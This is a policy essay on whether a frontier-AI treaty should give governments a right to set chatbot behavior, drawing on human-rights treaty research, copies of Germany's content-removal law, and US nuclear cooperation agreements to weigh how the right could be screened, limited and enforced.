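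Chad fits both explanations. Vreeland points out that Chad legalized political parties in 1992 and joined the convention in 1995. Hollyer and Rosendorff observe that its president, Idriss Déby, signed while fighting armed opponents, gained sweeping powers under a new constitution the next year, and stayed in office as several rebel groups negotiated an end to their insurgency. Individual cases like this can't show which motive mattered.

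### Do these treaties keep dictators in office?

In Hollyer and Rosendorff's first analysis, leaders of signatory regimes faced roughly half the risk of losing power at any given time. Signing may not explain all of this difference, because a leader who lasts longer has more time to sign. Their second analysis largely avoids this problem by looking at the year after a signature. They again found a lower risk, though the estimates were less precise and one of the four was not statistically significant.

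Deaths in civil wars fell after governments signed, as the theory predicts, but this result relies on very few countries that signed during a war. Counts of strikes, riots and other unrest mostly moved in the predicted direction too, but few of the changes were statistically significant.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, extended the analysis to twenty human rights agreements. They estimated that about 15 in 100 autocrats who had ratified none of them would lose office in their fifth year, compared with 9 in 100 of those who had ratified half. They also reviewed earlier studies and found little sign that joining reduces abuse in autocracies. One study that compared similar countries found that abuse got worse.

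There are three possible reasons why ratifiers last longer. Leaders who fear prosecution may fight harder to stay in power. Their opponents may give up because signing has convinced them that the leader is strong. Or strong leaders may be more likely both to sign and to survive. The treaty would lengthen leaders' tenure in the first two cases but not the last, and Hollyer and Rosendorff stress that they have not established which explanation is correct.

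### A treaty that restrains and one that empowers

These findings don't apply well to a right to set AI behavior. Joining the Convention Against Torture can signal a leader's determination because it puts him at personal risk. A dictator who told a chatbot to praise him would not face prison for it after losing power, so his opponents would learn little about his determination from his joining an AI treaty. He would also have no new reason to cling to office. Giving up frontier AI would hurt the country's economy and armed forces, but it would do so whether or not the government represses anyone.

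Vreeland's explanation doesn't easily apply to AI treaties either. Opposition parties want a ban on torture because their members are likely victims. They probably wouldn't campaign for the government's right to decide what chatbots tell voters, although they might support the treaty for the access to AI that came with it.

The right could still help a ruler survive by hiding his failures or making protests harder to organize. This effect would come from the censorship itself, so the torture studies provide no estimate of its size.

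Hollyer and Rosendorff cite research by Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons, who found almost no sign that countries get more aid, trade or other rewards for ratifying human rights treaties. Governments that signed the Convention Against Torture did not even get more praise from the US State Department. If promising to stop torture brings so little foreign approval, claiming a right to set AI behavior seems unlikely to bring much more.

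A government that signs the Convention Against Torture and then tortures people is breaking a promise, and its opponents can say so. But a government that used its right to set AI behavior to suppress criticism might be complying with the AI treaty. This supports critics of the right, because the government's opponents could not accuse it of hypocrisy unless the treaty also limited what the right covers.

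### How Germany's law spread

Governments can also cite a democracy's law to justify repression without signing a treaty. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to 50 million euros for systematic failures. It covered speech that was already a crime in Germany, such as incitement to hatred. The EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced it.

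Other governments soon wrote their own versions of the German law, according to Salina's *Repression by Proxy*, a blog post for the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships. Kenya's version called for the removal of accounts that spread "undesirable political content", a category missing from the German law. Governments from Venezuela to Vietnam banned more kinds of content, removed important rights of appeal and let officials file the complaints themselves. Under a 2022 Thai decree, once any user or the government complained about content that offends the monarchy, platforms had 24 hours to remove it, and appeals went to the ministry that had written the decree.

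These governments kept the deadline and the penalties but left out much of what protected users. Requiring platforms to act quickly on illegal content is easy to defend in Germany, where independent courts decide what is illegal. But in a country where criticizing the king is a crime, the same deadline helps the government silence its critics.

Vietnam controlled what its citizens could read long before Germany passed its law in 2017, so Germany's example did not create the desire to censor. Salina shows that the later laws resemble Germany's, but offers no evidence that companies, courts or foreign governments accepted them more readily because the idea came from Germany. The German law may have given the governments that copied it useful wording and a talking point for policies they already wanted.

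The bigger difference between the democratic and authoritarian laws may be what happened after people objected. Salina reports that criticism led India to suspend part of its rules and Britain to revise its plans, and that France's law was found unconstitutional. The authoritarian versions stayed in force. If democracies used a right to set AI behavior to protect privacy or historical accuracy, their courts and voters could correct mistakes. A government without independent courts could cite those democracies as a precedent without facing such correction.

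Kenya and Venezuela could choose which parts of the German law to copy, but members of a treaty would all have to accept its safeguards, unless it let them opt out. Governments outside the treaty could still copy the idea without the safeguards.

### An excuse for the company

AI companies that censor answers for a foreign government currently have to defend that choice to their customers and employees. They can say that local law requires it, but they can usually leave the country instead. A treaty would weaken the objection that they should leave, because their own government would be telling them to comply.

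Social media companies have sometimes used their freedom to resist. Salina says Facebook announced legal action after Thailand forced it to take down Royalist Marketplace, a group of about two million members that was critical of the monarchy. But she thinks companies usually give in to powerful politicians. Some governments make resistance harder by requiring platforms to set up a local office, which officials can fine or threaten. Turkey imposed this requirement in 2020 on platforms with more than a million users there, and Russia and Iran introduced similar bills the following year.

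A treaty right would be more powerful than a local office because it would reach the company through its headquarters. It would also take away the company's bargaining advantage of being able to refuse an order more safely when banning its service is expensive. Salina mentions losses of hundreds of millions in Russia, Nigeria and Myanmar.

Defenders of the right can reply that current arrangements already offer many excuses for repression and are mostly hidden. Even OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions in ChatGPT is voluntary. A treaty could require governments to publish their orders and companies to mark each omission. Users would then know which government was responsible, and companies would have a legal reason to refuse secret requests.

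This is a good reply if the safeguards are compulsory, because they would add something that does not exist now. If governments could opt out, most repressive ones probably would. The Convention Against Torture has two optional articles that let its monitoring committee hear complaints from other states and from individuals. Of the 122 dictatorships Vreeland observed between 1984 and 1996, 46 signed the convention but only five accepted both articles.

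Even compulsory rules need someone to enforce them. The UN Human Rights Committee can tell a government that it has violated Article 19 but can't make it comply. An AI treaty would have an unusual advantage, because the company supplying the model could refuse to carry out an unlawful order. The company's home government would have to support the refusal, possibly at the risk of losing a treaty member whose restraint it wanted.

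### Would it become a norm?

Authoritarian governments have long promoted the idea that each state should control the digital information on its territory. They raised it in the Dubai negotiations of 2012 and again in a UN review of internet policy that ended in December 2025. *A sigh of relief for democracies*, a commentary from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, describes China as the main advocate of "digital sovereignty". China presents this as a way for developing countries to own their technology and stop depending on foreign suppliers, and the idea has gained support among them.

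The final document instead reaffirmed the role of companies, researchers and civil society in running the internet and strengthened commitments to human rights. International IDEA sees this as a temporary reassurance and expects the contest to continue. It treats talk of sovereignty largely as a cover for state control, but it infers this motive from the governments' arguments and record. Some developing countries may mainly want the greater independence that China promises.

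A right to set AI behavior would give digital sovereignty the backing of a binding text that the United States supports, which it lacked in Dubai and in the UN review. If American diplomats had agreed that governments may decide what chatbots say, they would find it harder to object when China asked for similar control over search engines or news feeds.

In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), Tom Ginsburg argues that authoritarian governments increasingly use international law to extend their rule, as well as invoking sovereignty to keep critics out. One of his examples is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members, including China and Russia, have agreed to cooperate against "terrorism, separatism and extremism". These terms are vague enough to cover peaceful opponents, which is why the UN Human Rights Committee insists that laws define such offenses clearly. A right to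 remove "harmful" or "extremist" AI answers could be abused in the same way.

Membership in such organizations may also help rulers stay in power. Maria Debre's *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022) analyzed regional organizations between 1946 and 2010 and found that regimes were more likely to survive if they belonged to organizations with more autocratic members. Membership seemed to protect them against democratic challenges such as popular unrest, but not against military coups. Debre suggests that members give each other resources and legitimacy, and shield each other from outside interference.

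The treaty's membership therefore affects whether it legitimizes repression, as well as whether it restrains it. An agreement that included most NATO members would do little to protect an autocrat in trouble, since many members would criticize him. If the right drove democracies away and attracted autocracies, the treaty would come to resemble Debre's clubs. Those were regional organizations, though, and usually offered their members much more than a say over one technology.

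Defenders could answer that the treaty might set a narrower norm than the one already developing. States everywhere regulate speech within their borders, and companies routinely adapt to local law. The treaty could limit each state's choices to users on its territory, so a chatbot could no longer cite Thai law to refuse a user in Australia. But other governments probably would not copy this limit along with the power, given what happened to the German law's safeguards.

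### What would residents use otherwise?

The most common defense of the right is that repressive governments already censor AI. This is plainly true of China, which has blocked foreign chatbots for years and does not seem to need the legal cover that the right might provide. The defense is less convincing for governments that might otherwise hold back from enforcing their speech laws on a popular foreign chatbot, either because a ban would have downsides or because the company would probably refuse to comply. In those countries, the right could bring censorship that residents would otherwise have escaped.

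A related defense is that a restricted foreign model may still give people more information than one built under state control. Pan and Xu's comparison of American and Chinese models makes this plausible, but the Chinese government had not restricted the American models, and nobody knows how a version adapted to its wishes would compare. Gazzetta's tests of DeepSeek also showed that state control does not always make a model less useful.

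How a restricted foreign model compares depends on the alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrestricted foreign model answers 95 of 100 political questions fully and honestly, a restricted version answers 70, and a state-built model answers 40.

| What residents would use without the treaty | Questions answered | Change if they get the restricted foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| An unrestricted foreign model | 95 | −25 |
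| The same restricted model, through a private deal | 70 | 0 |
| A state-built model, because foreign ones are blocked | 40 | +30 |

Often nobody can be sure whether a government would block foreign models. If *p* is the chance that it would, and residents would otherwise have the unrestricted model, they can expect 40*p* + 95(1 − *p*) answers without the treaty. The restricted model, which answers 70, is better only if *p* is more than 25/55, or about 45 percent. If it answered 85, *p* would only have to be more than about 18 percent. Strict limits on the right therefore make it easier to defend even when the alternative is uncertain.

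Similarly, the UN Human Rights Committee says that under Article 19, restrictions should generally target specific content, and that blanket bans on websites or systems violate the Covenant. A government that replaced its ban on ChatGPT with a published rule against a few kinds of answer could therefore come closer to complying with the law, if the new restrictions passed the three tests. But a right to set AI behavior would not by itself oblige the government to lift the ban.

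Counting answers also ignores how much people trust them. Residents may doubt a state-built chatbot's claims about politics but believe the same claims from ChatGPT, especially if ChatGPT is usually right about medicine and programming. A foreign model that answered more questions honestly could therefore do more harm with its false answers. Marking omissions would help users see when information had been withheld, but a government that wanted people to believe a false account would not want a notice beside it.

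The argument that governments would have censored AI anyway is a weaker answer to the fear that the treaty would create a new norm. Even if the treaty changed nothing for people in China, lawmakers elsewhere, perhaps in countries that have never censored a chatbot, could cite it when writing their own AI rules.

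## Can the terms of the offer change who accepts it?

A treaty's sponsors can offer governments a right to set AI behavior, with conditions that burden a censoring government heavily but a rights-respecting one only slightly. Economists call this screening, which means designing the terms of an offer so that different kinds of parties choose differently.

### How screening works

The standard example is an insurer that cannot tell which customers are at high risk but can offer two policies and let people choose. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes a model of this by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. One policy covers the whole loss for a high premium. The other is cheaper but leaves customers to pay part of any loss. High-risk people buy full cover because they expect to need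 it, while low-risk people take the cheaper policy, so the insurer can infer their risk from their choices.

Screening works only if the condition hurts one group much more than the other. A condition that every government disliked equally would reduce membership without changing which kinds of government join. In insurance, screening also disadvantages the customers the insurer wants, because low-risk people end up with only partial cover. Democracies would similarly have to accept limits and paperwork designed for other governments.

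A treaty's sponsors can look up a country's regime type, but they can't see what its government plans to do with the right or how little it would settle for. Any government that likes the broad right has a reason to insist that it won't sign otherwise.

Conditions may also affect how a state behaves after it joins. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein's work on selection, argues that treaties can both screen which states join and constrain those that do. A disclosure rule, for example, might discourage a government determined to censor from joining and lead a less committed one to censor less.

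### Limiting what the right covers

The sponsors could let governments set AI behavior only on language, school curricula and published law. Estonia would still get almost everything it wants, which is AI that works better in Estonian and a good school tutor. A government that wants chatbots to repeat its political line would lose most of what attracted it to the treaty.

Language is the easiest of these to check, because inspectors who speak it can read the system messages and ask test questions. A ministry could still introduce political bias through vocabulary, such as an official name for a war or a disputed island. A curriculum can contain a false national history, so the treaty might limit curriculum defaults to school products.

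Relying on published law leaves the largest loophole, because governments write the laws. Requiring publication would at least rule out confidential lists of banned topics. The treaty could go further by accepting only laws that satisfy Article 19 of the Covenant, as part of a set of safety and human-rights limits that no state may override. Someone would still have to decide which laws meet that standard. Freedom House recommends Article 19's tests of legality, necessity and proportionality for any restriction on online content. It also advises companies that build AI with governments never to put localization ahead of human rights.

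### Showing users what is missing

OpenAI already promises to tell ChatGPT users when it omits something for legal reasons, and a treaty could require every provider to do the same. A democracy has little reason to hide a court order to remove a libel. But a notice that the law forbids discussing a massacre would partly defeat a government's attempt to make people forget it. The rule would be less of a deterrent to governments that censor openly. Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy is public, and a notice citing it may even reinforce the law's warning.

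Inspectors could ask a model the same questions from inside and outside a country and look for unexplained differences in its answers, but they would miss some. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, warn that when testing for dangerous capabilities, changes in prompt wording can greatly affect the results and nobody can anticipate every harmful scenario. An inspector looking for censorship would have the same problems.

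Governments could evade the rule by changing answers instead of omitting them, so the treaty would have to cover any change that a government orders. It could also allow local versions to differ only in their system messages and filters, which inspectors can read, and prohibit governments from ordering changes to a model's parameters. This would make some useful adaptation harder, such as training a model on a neglected language, so the treaty might need an exception for language training.

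Officials could also avoid written orders by telephoning the company's local office. Freedom House recommends that companies document informal demands as well as formal ones, which would give inspectors records to examine if companies kept them honestly.

### Courts and appeals

Freedom House says that laws should leave final decisions on removing content to judges. If the treaty required this, most democracies would have to accept some delay. India's three-hour deadline for removals, for instance, leaves almost no time for an appeal. An autocracy would lose far more if its judges were independent, but almost nothing if they did what the government wanted.

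An inspector can easily confirm that a court exists but not that it is independent. The court's record would help, because a government that has never lost a case probably controls the judges. But a government could manipulate this test by arranging to lose a few unimportant cases.

An international appeals panel would be harder to control. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam all rejected the dispute procedure in the cybercrime convention, which suggests that some authoritarian governments would find such a panel burdensome. The sponsors could give extra computing power to states that accept the panel. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, makes the general point that burdensome membership conditions can work as signals, because a state shows its commitment by accepting them. But some democracies also dislike foreign judges, so a refusal would not prove that a government wants to censor.

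### An expiry date

A fixed expiry date reduces the right's value to every government by about the same proportion, so it does little by itself to screen governments. It screens them better if renewal depends on how a government has used the right.

Suppose the right lasts five years and members can renew it for five more. Over the full ten years, it is worth 2 to an autocracy and 0.5 to a democracy, with half of the value in each period. If the autocracy has a 20 percent chance of renewal and the democracy a 90 percent chance, the right is worth

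autocracy: 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2

democracy: 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475

The autocracy loses 40 percent of the value, and the democracy loses 5 percent. Conditional renewal also addresses moral hazard, because the review covers what a government does after it joins.

Nobody can hide an expiry date, but a government could behave well just before the review or push for automatic renewal, which some American nuclear agreements include. The United States must conclude a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before it can export reactors or reactor fuel to another country. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2024) lists 25 such agreements, nine of which renew automatically. The Act also requires safeguards on transferred material to continue permanently. An AI treaty could similarly let the right expire while keeping the limits on frontier AI. But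 a state about to lose the right would have less reason to stay in the treaty, so the sponsors might be reluctant to let the right lapse.

A treaty could instead suspend the rights of members that violate it. The organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's rights and privileges in April 2021 for violating the convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, the case remained largely unresolved, partly because Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. Suspending a member's right to set AI behavior would not need the Council's approval if the treaty required companies to return to their normal defaults after a finding that the member had violated the treaty.

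### Who may claim the right?

The sponsors could offer the right only to democracies. In the example with ten states, the five that join would then be the same five that would join a treaty without the right.

Eligibility is easy to check against a democracy index, but choosing the index and the cutoff is political. V-Dem and EIU disagree about India and Indonesia. V-Dem rated the United States only an electoral democracy for 2025, so limiting eligibility to liberal democracies would exclude the treaty's likely main sponsor. Governments just below the cutoff would lobby for exceptions, and valuable partners might get them. India, for example, never joined the NPT, but in 2006 Congress exempted nuclear cooperation with it from some of the Atomic Energy Act's requirements.

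Poorer countries may also see such a test as great-power politics. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that competition between the United States and China shapes who gets the benefits of AI, and that sharing can leave recipients more dependent on one of them. A test of conduct, such as whether a government publishes its orders and allows appeals, would be easier to defend. It would also let an autocracy with modest aims qualify, and exclude a democracy that refused to disclose its orders.

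Governments denied the right to set AI behavior might build their own systems. If they joined the treaty anyway, they would still have to obey the cap on training, so they could only adapt open-weight models or train small ones. The greater danger is that they would stay out altogether. The NPT has survived even though India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, but a treaty on frontier AI might not survive even one state developing it outside the treaty.

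### Replacing the right with a vote

The sponsors could replace each country's right to set AI behavior with a vote among members on common defaults. The offer would then be less useful to a small democracy, which would need other countries' support to get the school tutor it wants. An autocracy could no longer impose its political line on models by itself, but it might gain more than it lost if its allies had enough votes to change models' answers everywhere.

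The power each group gains depends heavily on the voting rule. The broad right in the original example attracts three democracies and four autocracies. With a simple majority, the autocracies could set the defaults for everyone. A two-thirds rule would require five of the seven votes, so each group could block the other. Consensus would give every member a veto. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia used this power in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods. The Arrangement has no formal way to expel a member.

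Institutions can also reserve seats. The IAEA keeps 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election. A similar AI board would give the United States and China permanent seats, which might not reassure countries that want protection from both.

Voting might work better for approving each state's requests for its own users. Estonia's tutor would probably pass, and a ban on discussing a massacre might fail. Votes are easy to check, but governments could trade them. For example, autocracies could block Estonia's request until democracies approved one of theirs.

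### The ten states choose between two packages

In the original example, the common benefits are worth 5 to every state, and the broad right is worth 0.5 to each democracy and 2 to each autocracy. If the sponsors instead offered a narrow right, worth 0.5 to every state, along with one extra unit of access to AI, every state would get 5 + 0.5 + 1, or 6.5. The seven states with costs of 6 or less would then join, including three autocracies.

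If states may instead choose the broad right without the extra access, the autocracies prefer that option because it brings each one's total to 7. Democracies would get only 5.5 from it, so they keep the narrow package. Eight states join, half of them autocracies. The table adds two other offers and counts the units of extra access the sponsors must provide.

| Offer | Democracies that join | Autocracies that join | Autocracies' share | Extra access provided |
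|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad right only | 3 | 4 | 57% | 0 |
| Narrow right and 1 unit of access | 4 | 3 | 43% | 7 |
| Choice between these two packages | 4 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| Narrow right and 1 unit, but 1.5 units for the autocracy with a cost of 7 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 8.5 |
| Narrow right and 1.5 units for everyone | 5 | 4 | 44% | 13.5 |

The choice separates the two groups only if the extra access is worth less than 1.5. If the access is worth more than that, an autocracy gains more from the narrow right and the access together than from the broad right. Autocracies would then take the narrow package too, and their choice would no longer show that they wanted control.

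The narrow right also attracts no additional states in this example. One unit of access alone would attract the same seven, because no state has a cost between 6 and 6.5. This supports the objection that a right narrow enough to be harmless may be too weak to change any government's decision. The right could still be worth granting for the sake of schoolchildren in Estonia, but the sponsors should not expect it to bring in more signatories.

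### When is a signatory worth losing?

Refusing the broad right costs the treaty one signatory, the autocracy with a cost of 7. But offering it gives all four autocracies more power to censor, and three of them would have signed for the narrow package. If B is the benefit of the extra signature and h is the harm in each country that uses the broad right, then, ignoring the difference in access, refusing is better when

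4h > B

If the lost state could never have built frontier AI or is likely to cheat, B is small and the sponsors should probably refuse. If it is the only autocracy outside the treaty that could realistically build frontier AI, B could be larger than any plausible harm from censored chatbots.

Even then, the sponsors can persuade it in other ways. Half a unit more access would be enough, as the fourth offer in the table shows. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) describes a similar approach to nuclear weapons. It argues that uniform terms are wasteful because they have to be generous enough for the most reluctant member. In Verdier's model, states that give up little by joining accept the treaty's own terms, those that give up more get individual deals, and those that would give up the most stay out and face punishment.

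South Korea is one of Verdier's examples of an individual deal. When it planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea did not buy the plant. But Verdier assumes everyone knows each state's costs. When costs are hidden, the democracy with a cost of 7 could ask for the same deal as the autocracy, and so could states that would have joined for less. If all of them succeeded, the sponsors would end up with the last offer in the table.

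Penalties for staying out could have the same effect as extra access. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal to certify countries that meet international AI standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If these restrictions made staying out worse by 0.5, the last autocracy would join for the narrow package, and so would the democracy with the same cost. The restrictions would put less pressure on a state that could buy what it needed from other countries outside the treaty.

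### What happened to the nuclear "gold standard"

Civilian nuclear agreements have been a test of whether strict terms can separate governments with different intentions. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, since both can produce material for bombs. It also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. If the UAE starts either activity, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of the material it supplied. American officials hoped these terms, known as the "gold standard", would be a model for other countries.

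These terms spread very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) described a two-year dispute within the US government over whether to demand the ban on enrichment and reprocessing from every country or decide case by case. The Obama administration chose the case-by-case approach in December 2013, according to Kerr and Nikitin. Vietnam's agreement the next year contained only a political statement that the country intended to buy its fuel on the international market. Taiwan was willing to give up both activities, but Hibbs (2012), in *Taiwan and the 'Gold Standard'*, attributes this almost entirely to American leverage over Taiwan's security.

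American officials repeatedly asked Saudi Arabia to accept the gold standard, but the Saudis rejected both parts of it, according to a former head of the State Department bureau that negotiates these agreements (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). Saudi officials have also threatened to seek nuclear weapons if Iran gets them. The terms therefore separated two neighboring autocracies that a test based on regime type would have treated alike.

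But the Saudi government held out and got a better offer. In July 2026 the United States agreed to a deal that does not require the Additional Protocol and could allow enrichment. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that the deal could permit enrichment up to 20 percent and that its substitute inspections appear to cover only sites involved in the cooperation. Any enrichment depends on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). President Trump has publicly ruled out enrichment and demanded that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords with Israel, but the agreement's text does not require Saudi Arabia to join. As of December 3, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month.

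Saudi Arabia had no especially good alternatives. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) lists four other possible partners. South Korea's reactors contain American technology, so buying them would require a 123 agreement anyway. France's recent projects have run far over time and budget, and choosing Russia or China would cause political trouble. The United States seems to have given way largely because it wanted export orders and influence over the Saudi program.

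The concession may also weaken earlier agreements. The UAE's agreement indicated that other Middle Eastern countries would have to accept the same ban, and The National suggests that some existing partners might now have a right to renegotiate. If the sponsors of an AI treaty granted one capable autocracy a broad right to set AI behavior, members that had accepted a narrow right could ask for a broader one.

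The sponsors might find it even harder to avoid compromising on AI. The United States compromised despite its direct security interest in keeping bomb material out of the Middle East, and it has much less at stake in what a chatbot tells people in Riyadh.
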